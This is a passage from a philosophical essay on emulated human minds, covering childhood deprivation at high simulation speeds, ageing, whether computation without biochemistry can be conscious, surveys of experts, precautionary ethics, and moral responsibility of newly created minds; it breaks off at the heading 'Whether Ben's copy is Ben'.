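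Because the researchers assigned the children at random, foster care very likely caused the differences between the two groups. The trial may even understate the effect of foster care, because the researchers did not stop anyone from leaving an institution later and some foster placements broke down. By about age 12, children in the trial had spent anywhere from 4% to 100% of their lives in institutions, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*.

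Another study followed 165 children adopted from Romanian institutions by British families. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, but problems were much more common among those who had spent longer, according to *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*. Some effects lasted into young adulthood. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* found that children who had psychological treatment or special teaching tended to improve more, though the study was not a randomised trial.

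An emulated baby could suffer similar neglect in much less time. At *k* = 100, it would experience six months in 44 hours, so a technician who left it running from Friday evening to Monday morning could do it lasting damage. It might also be completely alone, whereas the Romanian children had at least some contact with staff and with each other.

Ana's case is less clear, because she had ten years of ordinary family life before her scan. Some abilities develop properly only if the brain gets the right input during a particular period. The Romanian studies suggest that some effects of care depend on receiving it in early childhood, but the children who stayed longest in institutions were also older when they left. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* points out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the age at which a child is deprived from the effect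 of how long the deprivation lasts. Nobody has run a similar trial on 10-year-olds. Ana would also have books, music and a virtual world to explore, which the Romanian children mostly lacked. It would still be reckless to assume that she could spend her adolescence nearly alone and become a normal 20-year-old.

### Sleep and the virtual sun

At *k* = 100, an experienced day lasts 14.4 clock minutes. If Ana's window showed the real sky, the sun would stay up for about 50 of her days at a time. A virtual world would therefore need its own sun that rises and sets every 14.4 clock minutes, with meals and bedtimes on the same schedule.

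Ana's brain also has an internal clock. In a group of cells in the hypothalamus, certain genes make proteins that build up and then switch those genes off, in a cycle of about 24 hours. A model that left out gene activity would need a substitute for this cycle, running at the same speed as the rest of the emulation. Otherwise Ana would lose her sense of day and night, or keep one that did not fit her surroundings.

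Without sleep, Ana might learn less and mature later, even if the model included everything she needed for both. The brain strengthens many memories during sleep, and early in puberty it releases its hormone signals mostly at night. An operator might still be tempted to skip sleep, since Ana does no useful work during the 4.8 clock minutes a night's sleep takes.

### Ageing without decay

Ana's neurons need not wear out after she grows up, because software does not suffer strokes or build up damaged proteins unless modellers include these processes. But Hanson (2016) argues in *The Age of Em* that emulations would still become mentally old, because minds lose their ability to adapt to new circumstances as they adapt to particular ones. He expects most working emulations to be near their peak productivity, at an experienced age of 50 or more. After a few centuries of experience, he argues,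 they could no longer compete with younger minds and would have to retire. If "a few centuries" means 300 years, Ana would reach that point at *k* = 100 before she turned 13 by the calendar.

Hanson bases this partly on software, which programmers often find harder to change as it ages. In *Why Does Software Rot?* he replies to the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who offered Linux as a counterexample. Linus Torvalds wrote Linux for one kind of personal computer, and after decades of changes it runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Hanson distinguishes a system's content, which people can change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which they can't. The more content people build on an architecture, the harder the architecture is to replace. Hanson suggests that Linux has lasted because its architecture happened to suit a stable problem.

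Ana could add a new piece to her repertoire without changing much else. But if musicians adopted a completely different keyboard after she had practised for 200 years, almost everything she had learned would get in the way, and a beginner might overtake her.

A critic in *Can you think of exceptions?*, an online discussion of Hanson's post, attributes mental decline to ageing cells. The critic notes that muscle and liver cells also decline, even though their tasks never change, and sees no reason to explain the brain differently. The critic adds that artificial neural networks can reuse earlier training when they are trained on a new task. A defender of Hanson's view replies that networks have some architecture too, and that it is far from obvious that ageing cells cause all of our mental decline.

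Studies of ageing people give each side some support. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *Understanding the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Age* (2016), reaction speed and working memory begin to decline on average in people's thirties or forties. In people without cognitive impairment, knowledge holds steady or increases into their seventies and eighties. Most people remain productive at work through their fifties and sixties.

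The timing of the decline suggests that damage is an important cause. *Stability or Change?*, a textbook chapter, describes quick, abstract reasoning as declining slowly until about 75 and then faster, especially after 85. People do not gain experience faster at 86 than at 46, so if experience alone caused the decline, we would not expect it to speed up so late. Damage to cells and blood vessels, however, does build up faster in old age.

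Hanson's view has better support from research on plasticity, the brain's capacity to change itself. In *Research on Human Plasticity in Adulthood*, Kühn and Lindenberger (2016) propose that plasticity falls from childhood onwards, while flexibility, by which they mean making good use of abilities one already has, rises until middle age and then declines. In other work, the psychologist Ulman Lindenberger gives two main reasons why older brains change less: they need to change less because a lifetime's knowledge already covers most situations, and damage makes change harder. Only the first reason would apply to an emulation. But Hanson's argument requires an inability to change, which isn't quite the same as needing to change less often.

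In biological people, experience and cellular ageing increase together, so it is hard to tell how much each reduces the ability to learn. Two of Ana's designs could help separate their effects. If the Ana who never matures keeps a child's ability to learn through 200 years of experience, then development or cellular ageing probably causes the loss in biological people. If she loses it anyway, Hanson is probably right that experience is the cause. The experiment would be cruel because it would keep a conscious child from growing up for two centuries.

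Without cellular ageing, a fully developed Ana could probably keep a young adult's reaction speed and much of her working memory while her knowledge kept growing. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy* describes research that puts people's best overall balance of abilities at 55 to 60, close to Hanson's figure, when moral reasoning, financial knowledge and similar abilities are included along with mental speed. But the people in such studies had ageing brains, so an emulation might peak much later.

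The modellers would have to decide where development stops and ageing begins, because there is no clear biological line between them. If Ana's simulated ovaries followed the usual timetable, she would go through menopause at about 50, after roughly 146 clock days. The laboratory could instead keep her hormones at a 30-year-old's levels, but nobody knows how that would affect a brain over several centuries.

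If minds do become inflexible, employers will want young ones. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson discusses his prediction that people would scan at least dozens of human children to provide flexible minds for an economy of emulations. Peter McCluskey, whom he quotes, has doubts about both this and Hanson's expectation that regulation would do little to prevent it. Such an economy would value Ana mainly because she was scanned at 10, and her employers would have reason to start new copies of her rather than let one copy grow old.

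### Whether copies would stay alike

Copies of Ana would have the same past but might not grow up alike. Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that even a perfect replica of a person would diverge from the original because brains are noisy. Neurons respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions, and this variation may help us learn and be creative. Shores cites evidence that the brain's noise is "pink", meaning that slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed this kind of noise as wild randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts and one odd event can have effects long afterwards.

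Shores compares the brain to a slot machine. If a copy of the machine always gave the same results as the original, anyone could use it to predict the original. A copy as unpredictable as the original would have to produce its own results. Shores suggests that an emulation with realistic noise may likewise turn into a different person.

Copies would probably diverge even without extreme randomness, but that does not show that they would become different people. Pink noise need not contain extreme events, since its values can follow an ordinary bell curve. A biological Ana has a noisy brain too. If she could live through the same ten years twice, she would probably turn out somewhat differently each time, and we would not say that someone else had replaced her. A destructive scan also leaves no original for the emulation to diverge from.

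When two copies of an emulation run fast, small differences between them have more subjective time to grow. Suppose the laboratory copies Ana on her first day and runs both copies at *k* = 100, with similar caregivers in separate virtual worlds. When her parents return five weeks later, they meet two young women who have each made about ten years of choices. One may be cautious and the other reckless, so a court would have to assess their judgement separately.

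## Whether it matters morally that a mind has no biochemistry

Even the most detailed version of Ana contains no oestrogen. Her hormone levels are numbers in a computer's memory, which the program raises and lowers as her simulated glands respond. Someone could give three reasons for thinking this matters morally.

A mind's lack of biochemistry could matter morally for three reasons. First, biochemistry shapes what a mind does. If the model used to emulate a teenager, Ana, leaves out a hormone that makes teenagers take risks, she will make different choices from a biological teenager. Second, consciousness may require real chemistry, in which case Ana could complain of toothache just as a biological girl would and feel nothing. Third, chemistry might matter in itself, so that Ana would count for less than a biological girl even if she felt and did all the same things.

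Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have equal moral status, whatever material their minds run on. They call this the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination. They argue that rejecting it would be similar to racism, because a mind's material has no more moral importance in itself than skin colour.

The principle is compatible with both of the other reasons. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that substrate matters when it affects what a being can do or feel, and they don't claim that a computer could be conscious. Someone who is sure that Ana feels nothing can therefore accept the principle and still think that deleting her doesn't wrong her.

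Modellers can add a hormone to an emulation to investigate whether it changes what the mind does. It is much harder to find out whether consciousness requires real chemistry, because a perfect emulation would behave the same way whether or not it felt anything.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that chips could support consciousness comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. The neuroscientist Anil Seth describes it before criticising it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Suppose that surgeons replace one of Ben's neurons with a chip that responds to every possible input exactly as the neuron would. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave the same way, and so does Ben. The surgeons then replace the rest of his 86 billion neurons one by one. Ben now has a brain made of chips and still behaves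 as he always did.

If this Ben feels nothing, his experience must have disappeared during the operation, either all at once or gradually. If it disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron ended it, although that neuron was no more important than the billions replaced before it. If it faded, then halfway through the operation Ben felt perhaps half the pain of a toothache but insisted that it hurt as much as ever. He would have been thinking clearly yet badly wrong about his own pain. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that Ben's experience survives.

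In a second version, the surgeons leave a piece of Ben's brain in place beside its silicon duplicate and switch control back and forth between them. If the two produced different experiences, the colours Ben sees might change with every switch, but he would never mention it because his behaviour would stay the same.

The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the substrate, Ben's experience will change during the operation, and he need not notice, because someone's experience can change without their experiencing the change. That is true, and people can miss surprisingly large changes in what they see. But Ben's mistake would be stranger than missing a change, because he would be wrong about how much his tooth hurts at the moment someone asks him.

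Another objection is that no such chip could exist. Seth gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. He also cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism. An exact replacement for such a neuron would need a metabolism too. Seth concludes that if the chips change how Ben behaves, we have no reason to assume that his experience stays the same.

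This is a serious problem for surgeons who want a perfect match, but an imperfect match might be good enough. Coffee changes how neurons fire without threatening anyone's consciousness. If the chips' errors were smaller than the brain's own random noise, Ben would behave as he might have done anyway, and we would still have to answer Chalmers's question about where the experience went.

The argument also needs another step to cover emulation. Ben's chips sit where his neurons sat and send signals to one another, whereas in an emulation one processor may update millions of simulated neurons in turn. A defender of Chalmers could continue the operation by merging two chips into one that does both jobs, then merging that with a third, until a single computer does everything. Ben's behaviour would still not change. But someone who thinks consciousness depends on how the physical parts act on one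 another could accept the replacement of every neuron and still reject the merging.

### Searle's water pipes

The philosopher John Searle held that brains cause consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs cause digestion, and he called this view "biological naturalism". In 1980 he considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. He imagined a man who speaks no Chinese running the same simulation with water pipes, opening and closing valves that stand for synapses until the pipes produce a good answer in Chinese. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand a word, and that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to produce a mind.

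The man would be an extremely slow computer. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on one signal a second, and the man turns one valve a second, he needs 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years, to simulate one second of thought. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that slowness could mislead us in cases like this. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves but no visible light, because the waving is far too slow. That person would be wrong to conclude that light is not an electromagnetic wave.

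This is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about the pipes, but it could also count against the view that slow emulations are conscious. The magnet produces no visible light at that speed, and if consciousness worked the same way, Clara, at *k* = 1/100, might be too slow to be conscious.

Seth makes the related point that a computer can simulate a rainstorm, but nothing inside it gets wet. He adds that we would be assuming a simulated person can feel anything if we replied that one in the storm would feel wet. A commenter on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* gives a better counterexample, noting that a simulated calculator really adds numbers and an emulated Atari console really lets you play its games. Both analogies are right about their own kind of process, but to choose between them we would already need to know whether experience is more like rain or more like addition.

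### Seth's case for life

Seth also has a positive argument, which starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain makes similar guesses about the inside of the body, such as the state of the heart and the gut, mainly to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad. He then argues that individual neurons also work to stay alive, by constantly repairing and rebuilding themselves, which a computer does not do. If experience arises from this self-maintenance, perhaps only living things can have experiences.

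Evolution may also have made the brain's functions inseparable from its materials. Seth cites the work of Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to configure computer chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only if their parts were in a particular position relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. No engineer would have designed them that way, but nothing in evolution requires software and hardware to be separate.

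Seth says that these arguments do not disprove the view that computation is enough for consciousness. He also allows that a living system not based on carbon might be conscious.

The early steps of his argument would not exclude Ana. Her model could estimate the state of a simulated heart and keep her simulated blood sugar steady. The argument excludes her only if the self-maintenance has to be real, and that step has the least support. Thompson's circuits show that what a circuit does can depend on its material, but an engineer who knew about the power supply and the temperature could have included both in a simulation.

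Seth's article has drawn several replies. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers biological naturalism indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* argues that AI could be conscious even if computation is not sufficient for consciousness. For example, a computer might be conscious because of some physical feature of its hardware. Ana's laboratory would then have to find out what that feature was and whether its machine had it.

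### Block and "meat machines"

Block also doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, but he puts less weight than Seth on life or materials. In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll about his article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, he distinguishes the role a part plays in a system from its realizer, the mechanism that carries out that role. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add, but they use different mechanisms. Block suggests that consciousness may require a particular kind of mechanism, although a neuron that used different ions from ours might still have the right kind.

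His main candidate is the way brains turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back. He points to comb jellies, which seem to have an almost purely electrical nervous system during at least one stage of life, and whose lineage never led to more complex animals. This is weak evidence about consciousness, because comb jellies have survived for hundreds of millions of years, and a nervous system could be bad at supporting complex behaviour for reasons unrelated to experience.

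*Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about Block's article, asks what a special biological mechanism for consciousness is supposed to do. Chemical signals affect a brain by making neurons more or less likely to fire. If an artificial connection has the same effect, it is hard to see what the chemical adds. Similarly, machines replaced animal muscle without copying how muscle works.

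Block could answer that moving a cart is something a muscle does, whereas consciousness is about what a brain is like from the inside. But that would make his view very hard to test, because if the mechanism changes nothing that a brain does, no experiment on behaviour could detect it. Block accepts that we would need a breakthrough to explain why biology mattered, and he does not claim to have strong evidence. He says we have to judge other beings by their resemblance to ourselves, and we don't know whether to look for similar computations or similar mechanisms. He gives each option a probability of 50%.

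If consciousness depends on mechanisms similar to ours, an insect may be a better candidate for it than an emulation of a human being.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) gives a more exact reason to doubt that emulations are conscious. According to IIT, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another more as a whole than they do separately.

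Take two switches, each of which copies the other's last position. From their present positions you can work out exactly how both stood a moment ago, which was one of four possibilities, or 2 bits of information. Now look at either switch alone. Its present position depends entirely on the other one, so it gives you no information about its own past. On an early version of the theory's measure, the integrated information is

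2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

A computer can simulate the switches by storing their positions in two memory cells. But the cells do not act on each other, because a processor reads each value and writes the new one. IIT applies to the actual hardware, so it makes no difference that the program describes two connected switches. In a 2024 analysis that Seth cites, Findlay and colleagues compared small networks of this kind with a simple computer that simulated them perfectly. They found that the computer had a very different causal structure, and concluded that a machine could simulate every neuron in a human brain without having its experiences.

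On this theory, Ben might stay conscious while his brain consists of separate chips wired together like neurons, but lose consciousness when the surgeons merge them into one ordinary computer. The same emulation could therefore be conscious on brain-like hardware but not in a normal data centre.

In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling IIT pseudoscience. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, under IIT, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human, even if it did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this result, but many people take it as a reason to reject the theory.

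### Simulated chemistry and real chemistry

Suppose Ana's laboratory tries to answer all these doubts by adding more biology to the model. It simulates every hormone, then nitric oxide, and finally the waste products inside each neuron.

This could satisfy a functionalist, who thinks that a mind depends on how its states affect one another and not on what it is made of. A functionalist might have doubted the first version of Ana because it left out nitric oxide, which changes how a human mind works. Once the laboratory adds it, that reason for doubt is gone. To a functionalist, it doesn't matter whether the nitric oxide is a gas or a number, provided it has the right effects on the rest of the model.

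Adding molecular detail to an emulation would not satisfy someone who thinks that consciousness requires real metabolism, because each added molecule is another number and the computer is no more alive than before. Much the same is true under integrated information theory (IIT), since a more detailed program on the same machine still runs on the same kind of circuits. Such critics would want the laboratory to change the hardware. For Block, that might mean chips with something like a brain's electrochemical signals, and for Seth, probably a machine that was in some sense alive.

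More detail can also make Ana more convincing without making her more likely to be conscious. If she moves from a crude model to a very detailed one, her descriptions of toothache may become indistinguishable from a biological girl's. A functionalist would be right to take this as progress, but Searle would expect it from a good simulation whether or not it was conscious.

### Whether speed could end experience

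If consciousness is a matter of computation, an emulation could be conscious at any speed, because only the order of the steps matters. In the January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that living things are different because they have to hold off decay continuously, which he thinks ties the brain's activity to physical time.

He also lists fine-grained timing among the features of brains that computation may leave out. For a sped-up emulation, it matters whether this means relative or absolute timing. Some researchers have linked conscious perception to groups of neurons firing together about 40 times a second. If an engineer built Ana from analogue chips and ran them at *k* = 1,000, the rhythm would rise to 40,000 times a second, but the neurons would still fire together and in the same order. Her experience would be at risk only if it depended on the absolute rate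 of about 40 times a second.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a conscious moment requires a physical event of at least 20 milliseconds by the clock, and that the event takes 100 milliseconds in a biological brain. In an emulation it takes 100/*k* milliseconds, so experience continues only if

100/*k* ≥ 20, or *k* ≤ 5

Clara would pass, because each event in her brain takes ten seconds. Ana would fail at *k* = 100. Her log would record ten years of experienced time, but she would have felt nothing, so multiplying her hours of pain by 100 would not measure any real pain.

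No theory discussed here sets such a limit, and an argument like Chalmers's counts against one. If the laboratory raised Ana's speed gradually in a virtual room that kept pace with her, she would have the same thoughts and give the same reports at every speed. A defender of the limit would have to say that her pain stopped somewhere around *k* = 5 even though she kept complaining of it.

Seth's view puts a more practical limit on speed. If a conscious mind needs real metabolism, it can run only as fast as its chemistry. Many biological reactions double or triple in speed when the temperature rises by 10 °C. If everything in a brain sped up by the lower of these figures, a fever of three degrees would give

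*k* = 2^(3/10) ≈ 1.23

and a much hotter brain would soon be dead. A living system with a different chemistry might run faster, but nobody knows how to build one.

Block agreed with Carroll that conscious experience is "intrinsically temporal", but did not suggest that it needs any particular duration. Integrated information theory does assign a time scale to experience: the one at which a system's parts are most integrated. Faster brain-like chips would have a shorter time scale, but presumably the same experience if their causal structure stayed the same.

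| If consciousness depends on | Would more simulated detail help? | Would changing *k* matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Yes, if the detail affects how the mind works | No |
| A brain-like mechanism (Block) | No, but different hardware might | Unknown |
| Being alive (Seth) | No | An emulation would not be conscious at any *k*, and a living machine could go only as fast as its chemistry |
| Integrated physical causes (IIT) | Not on an ordinary computer | Probably not |

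### Minds that nobody can copy

Aaronson has suggested another reason why a digital mind might have a different moral status. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he considers it an open scientific question whether anyone could ever scan a human brain, without destroying it, well enough to predict what it will do.

The obstacle could come from quantum physics. According to the no-cloning theorem, no device can copy every unknown quantum state. Suppose a device could turn a state *A* into *AA* and a different state *B* into *BB*. Quantum states can combine, and a physical process acts on each part of the combination separately, so the device would turn *A* + *B* into *AA* + *BB*. But two real copies would be

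(*A* + *B*)(*A* + *B*) = *AA* + *AB* + *BA* + *BB*

and the device has not produced the two middle terms. If a person's choices sometimes depend on quantum details of this kind, nobody could copy the person exactly enough to know what they will choose.

Aaronson tends to think that a being can have free will only if nobody could work out even reliable odds for what it will do. Ordinary randomness is not enough. We can't predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but we know the odds precisely, so he counts the atom as mechanistic. He is sceptical of the overall picture himself, and claims only that it is sensible and that experiments could refute it.

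In later writing, Aaronson connects the idea to moral status. A mind that people can copy, rewind and restore from a backup may not have the same claim to protection as one that is gone for good when it dies. Any digital emulation would be the first kind of mind, however much chemistry it simulated. Adding a random number generator would not change this, because its odds are known. An operator could even predict an emulation's behavior by running a faster copy. If Clara's inputs for the next hour were known and her program contained no randomness, a copy of her at *k* = 1,000 would get through that hour in 3.6 seconds and show what she was going to do.

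The proposal seems to conflict with the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, since two beings could function the same way and have the same experiences even though only one of them could be copied. It is also more convincing about death than about pain. Deleting an emulation that has a recent backup may well be less bad than killing a person. But Ben's toothache would hurt just as much if neuroscientists learned to predict everything he would say about it.

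### What the experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, conducted in February and March 2025, about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

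| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one at some point | 73% |
| Someone will create one by 2030 | 20% |
| Someone will create one by 2050 | 50% |
| Someone will create one by 2100 | 65% |

Participants considered brain simulations the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected AI based on machine learning to become capable of it first. Several of their reasons were familiar, including the gradual replacement argument and the lack of evidence that biology is necessary. Sceptics answered that computational functionalism is probably false.

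The 90% figure is much higher than Block's 50%, but Block was dividing his confidence between two approaches, not answering this exact question. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. But *AI and Consciousness* reports fairly similar dates from a larger survey of 582 AI researchers in 2024, with figures of 25% for conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. None of this is evidence about Ana in the way an experiment would be, since the experts have no better access to a machine's experience than anyone else. It mainly shows that people who have thought about the question do not consider her consciousness far-fetched.

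### Sandberg's precautionary rule

Given this uncertainty, Sandberg recommends caution. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a talk in which he suggested that we should perhaps assume that an emulation can have whatever mental life its original has. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, we should treat pinching an emulated mouse's tail as cruel too. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he proposes giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the model. He would also treat emulated people well even if we doubt that they feel anything.

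It is sensible for a laboratory with a few emulated mice to give them virtual painkillers, which cost almost nothing and could prevent a great deal of suffering if the mice are conscious.

Sandberg hopes that human emulations will eventually help to settle the matter, because we could ask them whether they are conscious and in pain. But a faithful emulation of Ben would answer yes whether or not it felt anything, because the biological Ben would have said yes. Block suggests a better test for AI systems, which is to train one without any human talk of experience and see whether it describes a point of view of its own. That test would not work for Ben's emulation either, because Ben learned to talk about his feelings long before his scan.

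Following the rule could harm people when emulations compete with them. Seth warns that if we give rights to machines that only seem conscious, we may be unable to turn them off even when they act against our interests. Caviola and Saad mention the related worry that concern for machines could leave humans worse off.

High speeds make this problem much worse. Let *p* be the probability that an emulation feels pain. If experienced time is the right measure, one clock hour of its apparent pain counts as *p* × *k* expected hours. At *k* = 1,000, this exceeds one hour of human pain whenever *p* is above 0.1%, so a technician who thinks an emulation is almost certainly unconscious should still treat it before a person who is definitely in agony. Sandberg's rule is even more demanding, because it requires the technician to act as if *p* were 1. Pausing the emulation would often avoid the conflict,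 but someone who rejects the rule can fairly object that a small chance of pain should not outweigh certain pain just because the emulation runs fast.

The rule can also be too optimistic. An early emulation might have damage that its original never had. Sandberg himself expects that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations whom we would have a duty to look after. If Ana's model left out a chemical that calms a frightened child, she might be in constant distress. Her carers would then underestimate how badly off she was if they assumed that she had the same mental processes as the girl in the scanner.

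Once Ana's emulation is running, it is safer to assume that she can suffer. Before the scan, however, her parents would be safer assuming that the emulation will not be conscious. If they assume it will be and are wrong, they will have let a laboratory destroy their daughter's brain without creating another conscious person.

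## Whether it matters morally how a mind came to be

Bostrom and Yudkowsky deny that the way a being came to exist can lower its moral status. Under their Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination (ontogeny is the history of an individual's development), two beings have the same moral status if they function alike, have the same conscious experience "and differ only in how they came into existence". Someone might object that Ana's emulation, even if it can feel pain, began when a technician loaded a file, whereas a biological girl grows from an embryo. Under the principle, that difference alone would not lower the emulation's moral status.

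Their argument relies on human cases. Few people now defend the once influential idea that moral status depends on bloodline or caste. In vitro fertilisation does not lower a child's status, and even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would count as much as any other. Origin can still affect moral status indirectly. If a procedure during pregnancy caused a fetus to develop without a brain, the child's status would differ only because the child had no mind. A child with the same condition from natural causes would have the same status. A botched scan of Ana would likewise matter because of the damage it did to the emulation.

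Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that the way a mind came to be can create special duties. Parents owe their own child things that they would not owe to another child exactly like it, and the creators or owners of an artificial mind may have similar duties. Ana's laboratory may therefore owe her electricity and company that it does not owe to another laboratory's emulation. If it secretly makes a hundred copies of her, it presumably owes the same to each of them. Her parents' duties to copies they never agreed to are much less clear.

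A person's history also matters in ways that have nothing to do with moral status. Suppose engineers built a new mind with exactly the same structure as a great surgeon's. The new mind would have the same moral status as the surgeon and might operate just as well, but it would have saved no lives and made no promises to patients. Guilt, debts, friendships and dates of birth also depend on particular past events. A mind can seem to remember such events even if they never happened.

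### Swampman

Some philosophers think that even the content of our thoughts depends on history. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagines that lightning destroys his body as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. Nobody notices any difference when this "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles.

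Davidson argues that Swampman does not recognise Davidson's friends, because Swampman has never met them. He also argues that Swampman does not mean "house" when he makes that sound, because Swampman never learned the word from anyone or used it about a house. Davidson doubts that Swampman has any thoughts.

The argument builds on an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which two physically identical people live on different planets. One learned the word "water" from water, and the other from a different liquid that looks the same. They mean different things by the word, although nothing inside their heads differs. Meaning therefore seems to depend partly on what a speaker has encountered, and Swampman hasn't encountered anything. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 58% accepted or leaned towards the view that mental content depends partly on things outside the head, and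 26% favoured the opposite view. Someone can hold the first view without accepting Davidson's verdict on Swampman.

Millikan goes further in *On Swampkinds* and concludes that Swampman does not think. She points out that he has no birthday, parents or native language. She argues that he is not even tall or short, since those words compare someone with a biological group and he belongs to none. On her account, a human brain has the function of thinking because of how it evolved. Swampman's brain has no evolutionary history, so it has no function to perform well or badly.

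Even if Davidson and Millikan are right about thought, it could still be wrong to hurt Swampman, because a toothache does not have to be about anything. His status as a person is more doubtful on their view, because without thoughts he cannot weigh reasons, and so he would seem to lack the sapience that Bostrom and Yudkowsky require for full moral status. Davidson says in a note that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right causal history. But it is hard to believe that spending a few weeks among real houses and friends would make him matter more, when it would not change how he felt or behaved.

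Ana and Ben differ from Swampman because real houses and friends shaped their brains, and the scans copied the results. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, similarly argues that even if Davidson is right, imaginary beings who receive a copy of a real person's psychology can have beliefs because of how they got them. So when Ben's copy says "house", he means a house.

A long stay in a virtual world could still make some of Ana's words ambiguous. Millikan discusses a man whom kidnappers secretly move to Putnam's other planet, so that he learned the word "water" around one liquid and now uses it around another. Ana learned the word "house" from brick houses but has since lived in a virtual one for ten years. If a contract promises her a house, her lawyer should check whether it means a brick house or a virtual one.

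### An adult mind started yesterday

Suppose engineers build an adult mind without scanning anyone's brain. They call him Dan, give him the reasoning and self-control of a 30-year-old, and make up a childhood for him to remember. They started him yesterday, and today he cheats a customer out of her savings. It is unclear whether we can blame someone who is a day old.

The philosopher David Zimmerman calls people like Dan "instant agents". According to Harry Frankfurt, whom Mele quotes, it does not matter how someone came to have their desires. They are responsible for what they do if they are wholeheartedly behind it and the desire to do it fits well with the rest of their mind. On this view, Dan is as guilty as any other fraudster.

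John Fischer and Mark Ravizza think history matters. On their account, people become responsible by taking responsibility, which means seeing that their choices affect the world, seeing themselves as fair targets for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, and basing both beliefs on their evidence in an appropriate way. Dan has these beliefs, but they rest on an invented childhood. He remembers his mother scolding him for breaking a window, but neither she nor the window existed. If appropriate evidence has to include the real consequences of his own actions, he is not responsible yet, but he could become responsible after dealing with real people for a while.

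Mele doubts that the beliefs need this kind of history. He imagines Phil, a kind man who has long believed that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Most people would give him credit, even though his new belief about himself came from surgery. The example is weaker evidence against the history requirement than it seems, because Phil has had a lifetime of real choices and Dan has had none.

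Mele thinks that certain kinds of history excuse people, but he does not insist that everyone needs a history to be responsible. Suppose a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind, and manipulators replace her values overnight with those of a ruthless killer. If she acts on the new values the next morning, he thinks she is not responsible. Dan doesn't have this excuse, because nobody has erased any earlier values of his. But Mele says he is undecided about instant agents, so he doesn't claim that Dan would be guilty. He suggests that our intuitions about them are weak because the stories can combine an agent's first responsible act with something as serious as murder, whereas a child's first responsible act might be helping a playmate find his shoes.

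Children also make it harder to argue that responsibility depends on how a person got their values. Michael McKenna argues that the values a child starts with are "just dumb luck", and that how the child got them does not affect whether the child is slightly responsible when first acting on them. If such luck does not excuse a child, it is hard to see why it should excuse Dan. Mele replies with the case of a nice little boy, Mickey, whom manipulators turn into a rascal overnight. It seems unfair to blame Mickey for being unkind the next day, even if he had never been morally responsible for anything before. Before the manipulation, he had at least begun to shape his own values by learning from what he did.

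The table applies the three views to a wrong that each mind commits on its first day of running.

| | Ben's copy | Dan | Ben's copy, after someone reverses its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible, if the copy fully stands behind the new values |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Responsible, if Ben's past counts as its own | Not yet | Not responsible |
| Mele | Responsible if it is Ben, otherwise undecided | Undecided | Not responsible if it is Ben, otherwise undecided |

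Mele's view has an odd result for the last column. Suppose operators open a stopped copy of Ben, replace his honesty with greed and start it. If the copy is still Ben, they have erased his values, and he has an excuse for what he does next. If the copy is somebody new, that person never had any other values and so has no such excuse. We can certainly blame the operators, but whether we may blame the copy depends on whether it is still Ben, which is a puzzle about personal identity.

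### Whether Ben's copy is Ben

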